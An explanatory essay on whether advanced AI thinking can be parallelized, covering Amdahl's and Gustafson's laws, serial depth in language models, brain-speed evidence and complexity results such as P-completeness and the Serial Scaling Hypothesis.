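# Whether Advanced AI Must Be Embarrassingly Parallel, and How Serial Steps Limit the Speed of Machine Thought

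## What the question asks and how parallel speed is measured

Parallel computing uses many processors at once on one job. Nearly all large AI systems run this way. A company that wants more computing power for AI buys more chips, because nobody sells a chip that carries out each step a thousand times faster. The extra chips may make an AI system think faster or only let it think about more things at once, depending on how much of its thinking has to happen in order, where each step needs the result of the one before.

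The answer matters to forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One imagined form is a speed superintelligence, which the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence* defines as a machine with the abilities of an ordinary human mind but a far higher speed. In September 2022 a participant in an online discussion, who said they knew little about machine learning, asked whether systems built with present methods could think a thousand or a million times faster than people. They doubted it because of clock rates, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. Intel introduced a 3 gigahertz chip (three billion cycles a second) in 2002. Ten years later the highest base rate of any production chip was 5.5 gigahertz, in an IBM model. The participant reasoned that if clock rates had stalled, even a very distant successor of the language model GPT-3 would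 take its steps at about the same pace as GPT-3, however many processors it had.

The respondent called intelligence "an embarrassingly parallel problem" and argued that brains manage with slow components. Clock speed limits how many layers a neural network can have if it must answer in real time, but not how wide each layer can be.

That phrase runs together three claims:

- Advanced AI has to run on parallel hardware. This concerns chips, and what manufacturers can build.
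- Thinking splits into independent tasks, which separate processors can finish without consulting each other.
- Steps that must follow one another cap the speed of thought, so that beyond some point more processors do not bring an answer sooner.

Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. A brain whose cells all work at the same time is parallel hardware, but the cells constantly signal to each other, so their tasks are hardly independent. Making tasks independent doesn't remove the cap either, because each task may contain a long chain of serial steps. In a weak sense the cap is always there, because any computation has some longest chain. The dispute is over how long that chain is for the kinds of thinking people care about, and how quickly a machine can complete it.

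### Independent work and work that only looks independent

Cleve Moler, the creator of the mathematical software MATLAB, claims to have invented the phrase "embarrassingly parallel". In 1985 he was writing programs for an early Intel parallel computer, a set of small machines ("nodes") that passed messages to each other. Some applications involved many matrices, or tables of numbers, each small enough to fit on one node, so every node could run the ordinary program on its own matrix and ignore the rest. In MathWorks' *The Intel Hypercube, part 2, reposted* (2013), he recalls that this was embarrassing because it was so easy and required no parallel programming.

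Rendering an animated film is a more familiar case. Suppose a computer needs an hour for each frame. A ninety-minute film at 24 frames a second has 129,600 frames, which would take one computer almost fifteen years and a thousand computers a little over five days. Rendering a frame doesn't require the pixels of any other frame, so the computers don't have to communicate with each other.

Moler's other programs behave differently because they spread one large matrix across all the nodes. To solve a system of equations by Gaussian elimination, the machine works through the columns in order. At each step, the node that holds the current column finds its largest entry, divides the other entries by it to get a set of multipliers, and broadcasts these to every node. All the nodes then apply the multipliers to their own columns in parallel, which is most of the arithmetic. But the next step needs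 the updated columns. For a 100-by-100 matrix, Moler puts the useful limit at about 16 processors. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the program was still getting faster at 128 processors, the most the machine had.

Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic multiplying matrices, a task somewhere between the film and the elimination. Each entry of the product combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second, and no entry depends on another, so a single chip that holds all the numbers can easily compute many entries at once. When the matrices are too large for one chip, each chip holds only a part and has to exchange rows, columns or partial sums with the others. The network then feeds the product into its next layer, and the chips must exchange results again. Such a job can occupy thousands of processors and still not be embarrassingly parallel, because it stops if the connections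 between them fail.

### Work, serial depth, latency and throughput

Two quantities describe how far a computation can run in parallel. Its work is the total number of operations. Its serial depth, also called the span or critical path, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, so the work is 1,023. With a running total, each addition has to wait for the one before it, so the depth is also 1,023. Adding in pairs takes the same work but reduces the depth to 10, because the first round produces 512 sums, the second produces 256, and so on until the tenth produces the total.

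With n processors, a computation of work W and depth D takes at least W/n steps, because each processor does at most one operation per step, and at least D steps, because the operations in the longest chain must run in order. A schedule that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready finishes within W/n + D steps. For the paired sum on 64 processors, these bounds are about 16 and 26 steps, and the actual time is 21. On 512 processors the sum takes 10 steps, and adding more processors doesn't make it faster.

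Depth depends on the method, as the two ways of adding show, and a programmer can sometimes find a shallower method for the same problem. Computer scientists suspect that some problems have no shallow method.

Latency is the time from the start of one operation or request to its result. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time across all requests. If a studio has a thousand computers that each take an hour to render a frame, its throughput is a thousand frames an hour, but an animator who wants to see one altered frame still waits an hour. Buying another thousand computers doubles the throughput but doesn't shorten the wait unless the work of rendering a single frame can be divided among them. An AI company that doubled its computers could likewise serve twice as many customers without answering any of them sooner.

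### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the classic case against relying on many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in production runs went to housekeeping, the management of data around the calculation, and that this share had barely changed in a decade. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve it, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. This limited parallel machines to five to seven times the speed of a sequential machine, regardless of the rest of the hardware. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

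His paper has no equation in it, but the one that bears his name follows in a few lines. Let a job take one unit of time on a single processor, and let p be the share of that time spent on work that n processors can divide among themselves. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as it ever did. The divisible part shrinks to p/n. The speedup S is the old time over the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

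Saylor Academy, a provider of free online courses, uses the example of p = 0.95. If a job takes twenty hours on one processor and one of those hours is sequential, then no number of processors can finish it in less than an hour, and the speedup never exceeds 20. 19 processors are enough for a speedup of 10, half the maximum, but going from 100 processors to 1,000 raises the speedup only from 16.8 to 19.6. Real machines do worse because the formula leaves out the time processors spend communicating.

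In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, John Gustafson (1988) of Sandia National Laboratories reported results that seemed to contradict that law. His simulations of beam stress, surface waves and unstable fluid flow achieved speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share of these programs was 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200.

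The explanation is that Gustafson's team had made the problems bigger. People who get a more powerful computer, he argued, seldom run the old problem in less time. They choose a finer grid or a more detailed model and wait about as long as before. The parallel part of the job grows with the number of processors, while the loading of the program and other serial parts stay roughly as they were. If p now stands for the parallel share of the time on the parallel machine, a single processor would need (1 − p) + pn units of time for the enlarged job, and the scaled speedup is

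S = (1 − p) + pn

The thousandfold speedup at Sandia is measured against a hypothetical run of the same large problem on one processor. Sandia did not solve its earlier, smaller problems a thousand times faster.

| Processors | Amdahl: same job, less time | Gustafson: same time, larger job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| No limit | 20 | No limit |

Both columns assume that 5 percent of the time is serial, but this is a share of the single processor's time in Amdahl's column and of the parallel machine's time in Gustafson's, so the formulas do not contradict each other. The enlarged job in the third row would take one processor 950 units of time, of which 0.05 units, or about 0.005 percent, are serial. With that serial share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950.

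Amdahl's law is the right one for asking whether an AI can "think faster", meaning finish the same thought sooner. If the goal is instead to "think about more", by considering more documents, more possible plans or more detail in the same time, Gustafson's law fits. The two goals can coincide when thinking amounts to a search through independent candidates, such as the combinations of a lock, because checking more of them at once also finds the right one sooner. For other kinds of thinking, a thousandfold gain on Gustafson's measure is no reason to expect an answer in a thousandth of the time.

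Gustafson's argument also assumes that the serial part doesn't grow with the problem. But a simulation that covers more time steps has a longer serial chain, since each step starts from the state the last one left. A bigger machine also may not be able to handle a much bigger problem in the same time. The work in Gaussian elimination grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so a thousand times as many processors can handle, at best, a matrix with ten times as many rows in the same time.

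### Why chips went parallel

Amdahl's preferred remedy, a faster single processor, worked for a long time. Clock rates rose more than a thousandfold, from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz (Hennessey 2020), and for three decades existing sequential programs ran steadily faster on new hardware, according to an article in the software magazine ACM Queue. This depended on Dennard scaling, in which each transistor used less power as it shrank, so a chip could hold more transistors and switch them faster without overheating. A chip's switching power is proportional to its clock frequency times the square of its voltage. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage with each generation, higher frequency meant more heat. If doubling the frequency also requires doubling the voltage, power rises eightfold, whereas adding a second processor core at the old speed only doubles it. Intel cancelled two planned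 processors in May 2004 as power consumption climbed, and Dr. Dobb's' *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software* warned programmers that their "free lunch" of automatic speedups was ending as the major manufacturers turned to chips with several cores. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributed the abrupt slowdown in single-processor performance to limits on the power efficiency of CMOS, the standard chip technology.

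But transistors kept getting smaller and more numerous, and manufacturers used them to add cores. Graphics processors (GPUs), which apply the same operation to many numbers at once, took this furthest. They suit neural networks well because hardware can carry out large matrix multiplications in parallel, as *Diminishing returns in machine learning part 1* notes. This is good evidence for the claim about hardware, but it doesn't show how much of an AI's thinking is sequential. The clock rate doesn't show this either. A modern GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but on Nvidia's A100 even a read or write to the nearest cache happens only about every 30 ticks, according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

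### Tokens, forward passes and chains of thought

A language model's natural unit of thought is the forward pass, which is larger than a tick. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of a word. In a forward pass, it runs the text so far through its network, layer by layer, to choose the next token. The program then appends that token to the text, and the next pass begins. The previous tokens are the model's only input and, as *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* stresses, its only memory.

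Splitting the arithmetic inside one forward pass across more chips shortens the pass, until the added time spent exchanging results exceeds the time saved. The layers must still run one after another, and so must the passes, because each pass needs the token produced by the one before it.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as tokens and then reads back. Asked for 17 times 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. The last pass then only has to add two numbers already written down. The same essay points out that the more incremental a sequence is, the less the model has to compute at each step. However, the chain is also longer. If a model has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens before answering, at least 100,000 layer computations have to happen in order. Running a second copy of the model on someone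 else's question doesn't shorten the wait.

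## Whether the brain shows that thinking is parallel

The respondent who called intelligence embarrassingly parallel pointed to the brain, which works despite having slow components. Computer scientists who built brain-like networks in the 1980s had already based an argument about serial depth on this observation.

### The hundred-step argument

In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) argue that the brain must do most of its work in parallel because neurons are slow. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to do anything, so at 5 milliseconds per step, half a second allows a chain of about 100 neural steps. The best AI programs for such tasks at the time were less general and needed millions of steps. Feldman and colleagues call this limit the hundred-step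 rule. It limits only the number of steps in a row, so the total work can still be enormous, because the brain has about 100 billion neurons to share it.

The same timing limits how much information neurons can send each other. A neuron's firing rate varies over a narrow range and its signals are noisy, so it can send only a few bits in the time available. Most of the information has to be in the pattern of connections, which is why researchers call such models connectionist. Each neuron can connect to thousands of others, while an element on a 1987 chip rarely fed as many as six.

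Extra neurons can't replace every missing step, though. Each eye sends the brain signals from about a million cells. The brain would need 500 billion neurons, five times as many as it has, just to have a separate one for every line that could join two of those million points.

In May 2009 J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on the future of AI, applied Amdahl's law to intelligence in *HEPP* ("human equivalent processing power"), a short Foresight Institute post. Hall reasoned that the new parallel processors wouldn't help much if intelligence is a strongly serial task, but that the hardware for AI was basically there already if it is parallelizable. Hall expected it to be parallelizable, because the brain seems to work by matching huge numbers of patterns in parallel.

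Hall thought that less brain-like designs would suit parallel hardware too. Vision, visualization and geometric thinking need the kind of computing that graphics processors were built for. Programs can also divide a search across processors, such as a search through the tree of possible chess moves or a genetic algorithm's search through a population of candidate solutions. Much of the rest of AI consisted of statistical methods borrowed from scientific computing, which was already moving to graphics processors.

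These examples show that AI has plenty of work that can be done in parallel. But Amdahl's law limits the speedup according to the share of work that must be done serially, and Hall doesn't estimate that share. A genetic algorithm can test all the members of a generation at once, but it can't breed the next generation until it has the results. A thousand generations therefore take a thousand rounds, one after another, however many processors are used.

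### From a glance to a month of work

The hundred-step rule applies to tasks that take half a second. A mathematician who works on a proof for eight hours a day over 30 days has 864,000 seconds, enough for more than 170 million consecutive neural steps. Nobody knows how many of those steps the proof needs to have happen in sequence. The mathematician may have spent the month on separate ideas, most of them useless, which a group could have tried at the same time and finished sooner. Or each day's work may have depended on a result from the day before. We can't tell which from how quickly the same person recognizes a face.

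Even for tasks done at a glance, the hundred-step rule leaves out the learning that came before. An adult can name a picture that quickly because years of learning what things look like and what people call them produced the connections that the hundred steps rely on.

The brain's parallel parts also depend on each other. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see in either of two orientations. When the cube seems to flip, the viewer's judgments about which corners are nearer all change together. Their simulation has 26 units, which stand for corners, lines and whole cubes, and 138 links. Units that fit the same orientation strengthen each other and suppress those that fit the other, until one orientation dominates. All the units are active at the same time, but none would be useful without its links to the others.

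Real brains also send signals backwards, from later stages of vision to earlier ones. *Differential destinations, dynamics, and functions of high- and low-order features* describes an experiment in which people told apart objects at the edge of their vision while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields. From about 210 milliseconds after an object appeared, clearer information about its category in the early visual cortex, where the eyes' signals first reach the cortex, was associated with faster responses. The study interprets this information as feedback from other regions. The finding is only a correlation, but it fits a system whose parts keep exchanging signals. In that respect the brain is much more like Moler's large matrix than like the frames of an animated film.

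### What evolution had to work with

In an exchange on an online forum, one participant argued that the only known intelligence is massively parallel, so people should hesitate to assume that a serial machine could be intelligent. The other side replied that evolution had produced a parallel intelligence, but there had been no failed attempt to produce a serial one. All organisms consist of large numbers of similar cells that signal to each other, so we would expect evolution to produce a parallel brain whether or not thinking requires one. A sequential computer fast enough for general intelligence would have been far less likely to evolve.

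The brain proves that a parallel mind is possible, but this doesn't rule out a serial one. An animal with slow neurons must use many of them at once to react within a second. An engineer isn't bound in the same way, because electronic switches are faster than neurons, by a factor of a million according to Feldman and colleagues. In principle, a fast enough serial computer can run any parallel algorithm by doing the parallel operations one at a time.

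That condition is hard to meet. A brain has 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, or 100 trillion connections. A program that updated each connection every 5 milliseconds would perform 20 million billion updates a second. A 5 gigahertz processor has only 5 billion cycles a second, about four million times too few. A more efficient program might need far fewer operations. Still, this is a decent reason to expect human-level AI to need parallel hardware, and it depends on how fast engineers can make a single processor, not on what evolution built.

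### One decision at a time

People are bad at making two decisions at once, even simple ones. Psychologists study this with an experiment on the psychological refractory period. A participant hears a tone and has to press one key if it is low and another if it is high. A second signal, which needs its own response, comes at the same moment or shortly afterwards, and the experimenter varies the gap. The first response takes about as long as usual, but the second gets slower as the gap gets shorter.

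*Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* reports a delay of several hundred milliseconds. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* reports that the delay can reach half a second or more. A half-second delay would add about 7 metres to the braking distance of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour.

The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, selecting a response and making the movement. According to *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, perception and movement can mostly overlap with the other task, but two responses can't be selected at once. Suppose perception takes 100 milliseconds, selection 200 and movement 100, so either task alone takes 400. If the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the participant has perceived it by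 150 milliseconds but is still selecting the first response until 300. The second response is therefore 150 milliseconds late. If the gap is 200 milliseconds or more, there is no delay.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the delay. *Learning of across- and within-task contingencies modulates partial-repetition costs in dual-tasking* lists the main candidates: a fixed bottleneck, a limited pool of mental resources that both tasks draw on, and a strategy of putting one task off to avoid interference. *Efficient multitasking* cites evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck from two types of experiment, in which some central processing of the second task went on while the first supposedly had the bottleneck to itself. The delay is well established, but it may not mean that the brain can't work on two decisions at once.

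Longer chains of thought also seem to run at this slow pace. *The Brain's Router* estimates that people need 100 to 500 milliseconds per step when they link mental operations into a new sequence, such as responding with the right hand to a red square. Half a second is long enough for a hundred neural steps but only one to five of these. The mathematician's month would then hold between 1.7 and 8.6 million of them, far fewer than the steps neurons could take in that time but far more than fit in a glance.

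### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024. The estimate counts only the choices that matter to the task, so a typist who hits a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text comes out the same. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes ten bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

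Slow fingers might be the cause, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information first and show what they know later. Blindfolded Rubik's cube solvers study the cube before they start, and one record holder did so in about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits.

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
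|---|---|---|---|
| Copying English text | 1 bit per character | 0.1 seconds per character | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Some activities have higher rates: 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Zheng and Meister think the speech figure is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. But a factor of four or five is small compared with the gap they want to explain. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

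They attribute much of this gap to a change from parallel to serial processing. The retina produces a million output signals, each from its own small patch of the image, and the visual cortex analyses the patches in parallel. But a guest at a party can follow only one conversation at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one.

The refractory period is better evidence of a serial bottleneck than the figure of 10 bits per second, which measures the information in people's choices rather than the number of steps they take to reach them. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. The rate would be the same whether the player followed a single long line of play or compared many short ones.

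Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He still found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Sauerbrei and a colleague later published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, which *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites as an example of resistance to the claim.

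Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but mainly as a form of learning. Experimenters once raised kittens among vertical stripes, which cut the range of orientations the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, the kittens learned only about two bits. This is a fair point about how little the brain may store from what it sees, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei, whose examples are about controlling movement from moment to moment.

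Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, accepts 10 bits a second as a measure of high-level choices. Someone turning a Rubik's cube decides only which face to turn next, while practised movements, the spinal cord and the sense of touch guide the fingers. Jiang leaves open whether people also have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never shows in their behaviour. If they do, 10 bits a second is how fast people express their thoughts, and the thinking itself could be faster.

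A shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain why people can follow only one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister mention a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons that makes simple decisions much as monkeys do. Hundreds of these circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. They suggest that we inherited the limit from early nervous systems, which steered an animal towards food, because an animal is in one place and can move in only one direction at a time. The body may also have set the speed of the brain's rhythms. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms kept similar frequencies, and Jiang reports the neuroscientist Buzsáki's suggestion that the brain has to keep time with the muscles, whose basic proteins hardly changed.

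If that is right, the argument from evolution also undermines the claim that human deliberation proves thinking must be serial. A machine need not inherit a jellyfish's way of looking for food, and a chess program can examine thousands of lines of play at once. Within a single line, though, it has the same difficulty as the grandmaster, because neither can work out the best reply to a move until that move is specified.

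## Problems that more processors cannot speed up

Many computations that seem to require a strict sequence of steps can be shortened. For example, a list of numbers can be summed by adding pairs at the same time, rather than adding one number after another. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and hardware problems require, have spent decades trying to find out which sequences no method can shorten.

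### P, NC and P-complete problems

The theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions about an input of size n, such as a list of n numbers. The class P contains the questions an ordinary sequential computer can answer in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or 5n³. The class NC contains the questions a parallel computer can answer in polylogarithmic time, meaning a fixed power of log n, with a polynomial number of processors. For a million items, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400, so a few hundred parallel rounds might replace millions of sequential steps.

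The parallel computer in this definition is an idealized machine in which any processor can access any part of a shared memory in one step. Theorists use several versions, which differ in what happens when two processors need the same part of memory at once. According to *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026), the choice of version changes the running time by at most a polylogarithmic factor and the number of processors by at most a polynomial factor, so NC contains the same problems under every version.

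One processor can simulate polynomially many by doing their work in turn, so every problem in NC is also in P. Most researchers believe that P also contains problems outside NC. Those problems would be inherently serial, because one processor can solve them in polynomial time but no polynomial number of processors can solve them in polylogarithmic time.

A problem that is usually solved serially may still have a fast parallel algorithm. Moler's program for Gaussian elimination had to go through a matrix column by column. But each unknown in a system of linear equations is also a ratio of determinants, and Berkowitz's algorithm computes a determinant using only additions and multiplications. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, cites a general result that such a computation can be done with a depth of about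 (log n)². Solving linear equations is therefore in NC.

Finding a parallel shortcut can take decades. Suppose a matchmaker has n men and n women, knows who is willing to date whom, and wants to know whether everyone can have a willing partner. Computer scientists have long known that this question is in P, but from the 1980s they couldn't tell whether it was in NC. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reports that in June 2026 Chatterjee and four colleagues posted a proof that it is.

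P-completeness is better evidence that a problem is inherently serial than a long failure to find a parallel shortcut. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel computation can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore put all of P into NC. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, because it would speed up thousands of unrelated problems at once.

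These classes are only a rough guide to real machines. A method that needs n³ processors is impractical for a million items, since nobody has 10<sup>18</sup> processors. A P-complete problem can still run much faster on parallel hardware. If one processor needs n² steps, n processors might need only n steps, which for a thousand items is a thousandfold speedup. P-completeness is only a reason to doubt that the time can fall to a power of log n.

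### A circuit, gate by gate

The standard P-complete problem is the circuit value problem. A circuit consists of gates joined by wires, and each wire carries a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The problem is to find the output of the last gate, given the wiring and the circuit's inputs.

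Here is a small circuit with the inputs a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0:

| Gate | Calculation | Output | Earliest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a AND b | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | c OR d | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | NOT gate 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | gate 3 AND gate 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | NOT gate 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | gate 5 OR gate 2 | 1 | 5 |

One processor takes six steps. Two processors take five, because they can evaluate gates 1 and 2 at the same time, and a third would not help. This circuit also has a shortcut. An OR gate with a 1 among its inputs always outputs 1, so once we know gate 2's output, we know gate 6's and can skip the gates in between. But a method for the circuit value problem has to work on every circuit, including those without such a shortcut.

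The problem is P-complete because any computer program can be turned into a circuit. At each tick of its clock, a computer passes the contents of its memory through the same logic to get the new contents. If we draw one copy of that logic for every tick, a program that runs for a million ticks becomes a circuit about a million layers deep. The circuit is easy to draw in parallel because its layers are all alike. A fast parallel way to evaluate circuits would therefore give the result of any program in P without running its steps in order.

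Depth alone doesn't make a circuit hard to parallelize, though. Suppose only one wire runs from each layer to the next. A processor assigned to a layer can work out in advance what the layer will output for a 0 and for a 1. Two neighbouring processors can then combine their results into a two-row table that covers both layers, and after ten rounds of such pairing, a single table covers a thousand layers. But with 100 wires between layers, each table needs 2<sup>100</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. The circuits that are hard to parallelize are deep and also pass a lot of information from each layer to the next.

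### Rule 90 and Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together. In the simplest kind, the new value of a cell depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight combinations of three old values, so a table of eight outputs defines the rule:

| Old left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
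| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule's name is its outputs read as a binary number. The problem is to find a given cell's value after N steps.

In Rule 90, a cell's new value is the XOR of its two neighbours, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. After two steps, the cell is the XOR of its neighbours' values after one step. Each neighbour's value after one step is the XOR of the starting values of the centre cell and the cell two places from the centre on that neighbour's side. The centre cell's starting value appears twice and cancels out, leaving the XOR of the two starting cells at distance 2. Repeating the argument with double steps gives distance 4 after four steps, and in general a cell after 2<sup>k</sup> steps is the XOR of the two starting cells at distance 2<sup>k</sup>.

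Any number of steps is a sum of powers of two. A thousand is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so six jumps replace a thousand steps. Finding one cell by simulating every step would take about 500,000 XOR operations. Using the jumps, we can compute it as the XOR of 64 starting cells, which takes 63 operations, or six rounds in parallel. A million steps take seven jumps.

In Rule 110 a cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour was 1, unless all three cells were 1. This rule lacks the cancellation that makes jumps possible in Rule 90. Matthew Cook proved that patterns moving along the row can collide in ways that imitate any computer. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, infer from this that Rule 110 is inherently serial, but the inference also requires the imitation to be efficient. If it were too slow, skipping steps of Rule 110 might save no time in the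 imitated computation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that the imitation needs only polynomially more steps. Predicting Rule 110 is therefore P-complete, and nobody expects to find jumps like those of Rule 90 that work for every starting row.

A computer can still make smaller jumps. A cell's value after ten steps depends on 21 starting cells, so a computer with a table of 2<sup>21</sup> entries, about two million, can advance ten steps with one lookup per cell. A jump of 20 steps needs about two trillion entries, because each further step multiplies the table's size by four.

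Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved in 1985 that a similar exchange works for any computation. Suppose a Turing machine, a simple model computer that reads and writes one square of a tape at a time, runs for 10,000 steps. In 100 steps it can read at most 199 squares. If each square holds a 0 or a 1, there are 2<sup>199</sup> possible patterns, or about 8 × 10<sup>59</sup>. With a processor for every combination of pattern and internal state, a parallel computer can work out in 100 steps what the machine would do in each case. It then looks up 100 results one after another, and finishes in about 200 steps instead of 10,000. In general, T steps fall to about the square root of T. But the Earth has only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms, so nobody could build this computer. The definition of NC excludes such methods by allowing only a polynomial number of processors.

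### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Liu and colleagues apply this theory to machine learning. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, such as reasoning, making decisions and modelling systems that change over time, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They conjecture that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical questions.

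Liu and colleagues introduce the idea with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many squares independently, while in a hard one each square depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors help only with the stack. The example is clear but slightly awkward, because processors can try different guesses at a hard puzzle at the same time. On ever larger grids, the main difficulty is the enormous number of guesses. They say that for problems outside P, the exponential amount of computation matters more than serial depth.

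The argument about many-body mechanics is much like the one about Rule 110. The problem is to predict, to a fixed precision, the positions of N particles at some later time from their starting positions and momenta. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of billiard balls, in which a ball's presence or absence on a path stands for 1 or 0 and collisions act as logic gates. A method that could predict how any arrangement of balls evolves without following the collisions could also predict the result of any program in P without running it.

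But most collections of particles aren't computers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case and that a parallel method may handle most of the instances that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and it can take far fewer serial steps than an exact one. For example, an engineer can find the pressure of a gas in a box using a formula that includes the temperature and the number of molecules, without knowing where any one molecule is.

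The amount of serial work in a prediction also depends on what the program stores. Liu and colleagues discuss programs that predict the next frame of a video. If the program keeps track of where every object is and how it is moving, the next frame takes one small step, but if it loses track of a ball that rolled behind a sofa, it has to replay the ball's collisions from the last time the camera saw it. They suggest that this is one reason video generators often produce physically inconsistent results, though they didn't test it. Keeping track of the objects doesn't remove the serial work, but it lets the program spread that work over the whole video and avoid a long wait at the end.

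### A game with no fast way to play well

For decisions, Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an invented game. The player sees a circuit of AND and OR gates, the circuit's inputs, and a separate chain of k gates that all output 1. On the first move, the player picks a gate from either the circuit or the chain, and the other structure disappears. The player can then pick one more gate per turn. At the end, the reward is the depth of the deepest picked gate if every picked gate outputs 1, and zero otherwise.

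The chain is worth k and the circuit is worth d, the depth of its deepest gate that outputs 1. The player has to evaluate the circuit to find d. If the chain has 50 gates and d is 200, a player who takes the chain gives up three quarters of the possible reward.

Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating d to within a constant factor is P-complete. The new theorem shows that anyone who plays the game reasonably well must be making such an estimate. Suppose a fast parallel program always earned at least half of the best possible reward. We could take a circuit with 1,000 gates, set up eleven games that each offer a choice between the circuit and a chain of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 gates, and compute the program's first move in all of them at once. To earn at least half of the best reward, the program can choose a chain of k gates only if k is at least half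 of d, and it can choose the circuit only if d is at least half of k. If it chooses the circuit over a chain of 32 gates but chooses a chain of 64 gates over the circuit, d must lie between 16 and 128.

The program would thus have estimated d to within a constant factor in a few parallel rounds, which is impossible unless P equals NC. The same argument applies to a program that earns only a tenth or a hundredth of the best reward, so settling for approximately good play doesn't help in this game. This result is stronger than those for billiard balls and Rule 110, which concern exact predictions.

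But the game is hard because its designers put a P-complete problem into the first move. The theorem proves that some decision problems are inherently serial, but not whether driving a car or running a warehouse is one of them. Liu and colleagues conjecture that serial problems are fairly common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, because other P-complete problems are hard to approximate too.

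They also list ways around the theorem. P might equal NC, though they think this unlikely. A user might accept terrible results in rare cases. A program can also take the serial steps before it acts, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. The most interesting way is to do the serial work earlier, through a long learning process that may discover a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is quick to apply. People who name a picture in half a second rely on years of learning in this way. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it covers only circuits that a computer with very little memory can write out, and the circuit for a policy that took years to learn need not be one of them.

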